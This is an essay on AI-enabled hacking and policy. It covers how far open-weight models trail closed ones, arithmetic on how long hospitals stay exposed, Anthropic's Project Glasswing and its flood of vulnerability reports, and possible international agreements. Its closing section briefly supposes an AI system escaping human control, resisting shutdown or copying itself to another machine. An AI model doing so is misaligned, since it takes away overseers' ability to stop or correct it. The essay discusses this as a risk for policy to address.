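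Refusals hardly hindered the open models in these tests, which were also cheap to run. One attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

For AI in general, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On the index it used, which combines many tests into one score, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity, measured in October with the newer GLM-5.3.

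Those figures are for the best open models, which are often too large for a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. People who can't rent bigger machines may therefore have to wait longer than those averages.

### How long systems stay exposed

Suppose that a new closed model can find and exploit flaws in the software that hospitals use, and that finding the flaws, writing the fixes and installing them would take three months each. Nobody has measured these times for hospitals as a whole, so the nine months are only an assumption. If the work starts when the closed model comes out:

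months of exposure = repair time − lag

With a lag of seven months, the exposure is 9 − 7 = 2 months. With a lag of four, it is 9 − 4 = 5 months.

Most hospitals would finish before the last one does. If repairs proceed at a steady pace over R months and open models catch up after L months, the average hospital is exposed for:

(R − L)² ÷ 2R

That gives an average exposure of 25 ÷ 18, or about 1.4 months, for a lag of four months, and 4 ÷ 18, or about 0.2 months, for a lag of seven. Three more months of delay would cut the average exposure by 84 percent. But the hospitals that finish last probably have the least money and the fewest technicians, and attackers can look for those hospitals.

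Defenders can also start before the public gets the closed model. The next table adds a two-month head start and assumes that open developers begin catching up only at the public release.

| Situation | Repair time | Exposure with a four-month lag | Exposure with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs start at the public release | 9 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| Repairs start two months earlier | 9 months | 3 months | None |
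| Defenders also find the flaws two months faster | 7 months | 1 month | None |
| The flood of findings then delays the fixes by six months | 13 months | 7 months | 4 months |

The assumption about open developers probably overstates how much keeping a closed model private delays them. It slows those who learn from the model's answers, but others make the same advances on their own. If all of them did, holding back the closed model would not delay open models. The last row shows that finding flaws faster achieves little if nobody has time to fix them.

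### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has tried early access on a large scale. On 7 April 2026 it announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the first organisations to get access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. About 150 more followed in June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That month Anthropic also launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, so the first partners had a head start of about two months.

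The partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software had a harder time fixing flaws. In its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that by 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them (14 percent). This was after only six weeks, and developers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies that used a weaker Claude model on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, since they did not have to wait for volunteers to make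 the fixes.

By November the backlog had grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public list gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November, bringing the totals to 37,966 and 217. Many findings may not matter much. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and rated six others as low severity.

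The list makes the project look worse than it was. It seems to cover only Anthropic's own scan of open-source software, since Mozilla's 271 fixes alone would exceed its total. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, also traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of listed fixes. Only two of the 442 are known to have been used in attacks. Attackers may have had little use for the flaws, or defenders may have fixed them first. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic had withheld the details outsiders would need to judge the May figures.

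Early access clearly speeds up the search for flaws and helps organisations that can repair their own code, but the last row of the table may be more accurate for software that depends on volunteers.

Publishing a fix also creates a danger, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs. Anthropic warns that AI has made this much easier, and Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could identify the flaw from the fix before users had received the update. A hospital that takes three months to install a fix may be less safe during those months than it was before the fix was published.

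Glasswing was one company's decision, and a competitor could have released a similar model to everyone in April. An agreement could require any developer whose model passed a set level of hacking ability to give defenders a few months with it before anyone else. A developer of open models would have to wait that long before publishing the weights. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, but its delay would shorten the exposure by only two weeks.

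### What signers can do by themselves

Governments and companies could agree on at least four measures without the consent of a single modifier.

| Measure | What the signers would do | How it reduces exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Tell one another when a closed model reaches an agreed level of ability | Repairs start sooner |
| Shared tests | Run the same tests on closed models and on each important open release | Defenders know how much time they have |
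| Incident reports | Report attacks that used AI, whoever made the model | Defenders can first fix what attackers are using |
| Defensive funding | Pay for fixes, and for hospitals and utilities to install them | Repairs take less time |

Someone who publishes a modified model can shorten the time available for this work but cannot undo it. Writing a fix for a widely used program follows the best-effort rule, because once one person has written it well, everyone can install it. The protection from installing it is closer to a sum of everyone's efforts, and each hospital that updates its computers mainly protects itself. Signers therefore have a selfish reason to keep this part of the agreement, but they often have no such reason to keep a promise not to publish something.

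Early warning is probably the hardest of the four for rivals. A government that reports a new hacking ability also reveals how advanced its companies are, and intelligence agencies use unrepaired flaws to spy. The United States and China could limit the warning to the type and level of ability, without naming flaws. They already have the incident channel they announced in September 2026. Scholars from both countries have also met in an unofficial dialogue since 2019, and Brookings has published their essays on whether the two governments could work together against non-state actors' misuse of AI.

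Tests are easier to share, since anyone can download an open model, but governments have to choose to include open models in their testing. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risks but has reportedly left out open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Leaving them out makes it harder to tell when a buffer is ending.

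Money would help most where repairs are slowest. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company gave $4 million to open-source security organisations through Glasswing and later set up a fund with $35 million in credits for its models. Credits are useful for checking reports and drafting fixes, but the maintainers who asked for fewer reports were short of people. Governments could pay for more people without requiring the volunteers to promise anything in return.

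### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, should become central to how societies deal with AI. They consider advanced AI transformative, but expect the pace of its effects on society to be set by people and organisations, which change more slowly than AI improves. They see existing institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform. They favour many kinds of defence, including alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and call resilience the most neglected.

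Backup systems and trained staff suit an agreement that some developers will never join, because they help against attacks using any AI model, including one nobody knew about. They also help against attacks that involve no AI. Signers could promise results that others can check, such as installing critical fixes in hospitals within two weeks or restoring a power company's computers from backups within a day.

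But if organisations change slowly, they will also be slow to defend themselves, and a criminal gang has much less to reorganise than a hospital. A critic of open releases quoted by The Next Web says a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that this is why work on defences should start now. That is a reasonable reply, but the work might still not be finished in time.

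### Defences that take years

The few months by which open models lag are of little use if the defence takes years. Software developers can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people. This delay is why Dario Amodei of Anthropic expressed worry about engineered viruses in July. If a defence took three years and open models lagged by four months, people would be exposed for 32 months. Doubling the lag would reduce that only to 28.

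Early warning about models and early access to them would therefore achieve little against a new virus if governments waited for the warning before they began preparing. Agreements to limit what developers publish would still be useful, including duties to test models before release and to leave dangerous biology out of the training data. So would agreements on defences that work without knowing the virus. Toner mentions stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and a universal flu vaccine. She also suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would put the duty on companies that sell a physical product and are much easier to find than people who modify models.

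Some of this work is already late. Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer had begun, because models were so close to helping novices make known viruses. Governments that started a three-year programme then would still be partway through it.

### A shrinking buffer

Open models may not stay four months behind closed ones. AISI's estimate of the lag in cybersecurity fell between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI also warns that its result cannot be used to predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April.

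The lag could also end suddenly. Someone could steal a closed model's weights and publish them. Toner points out that a new technique could make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Amodei argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones.

If the lag in the hospital example fell to one month, the exposure would rise to eight months. An agreement with a timetable based on today's lag would fail, and a head start for defenders would help only if the closed model stayed secure. Incident reports would become more useful because more attacks would reach unrepaired systems. Funding for faster repairs would keep its value, since cutting the repair time by a month reduces the exposure as much as lengthening the lag by a month. Repair time also depends on the signers, while the lag depends partly on people outside the agreement.

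Duties that begin when an open model reaches a certain score on shared tests, rather than on a fixed date, could make the agreement more robust. Signers would still need to do some work in advance, because finding out that the buffer is over does not repair anything.

### A system that nobody controls

Some people worry more about an AI system escaping human control than about people misusing one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes that a single such system could cause a catastrophe that nobody recovers from. If so, more time to repair hospitals' software would not prevent it. Toner says her argument does not cover this danger. People have long adapted to criminals using new tools, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

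For readers who share this fear, an agreement matters only if it prevents the system from being built, as the institute's proposed halt on training above certain limits is meant to do. Toner is more hopeful about controls aimed at the frontier than about controls on a fixed ability. Limits on chip sales cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they can reduce the number of groups able to assemble the hundreds of thousands that a frontier model may need. She also thinks features built into chips might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance, although these features need much more technical work.

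Early warning and incident reports would still have a supporting role. A report that a model had resisted shutdown or copied itself to another machine could persuade governments to agree to a halt they now reject, provided people could still stop that model.
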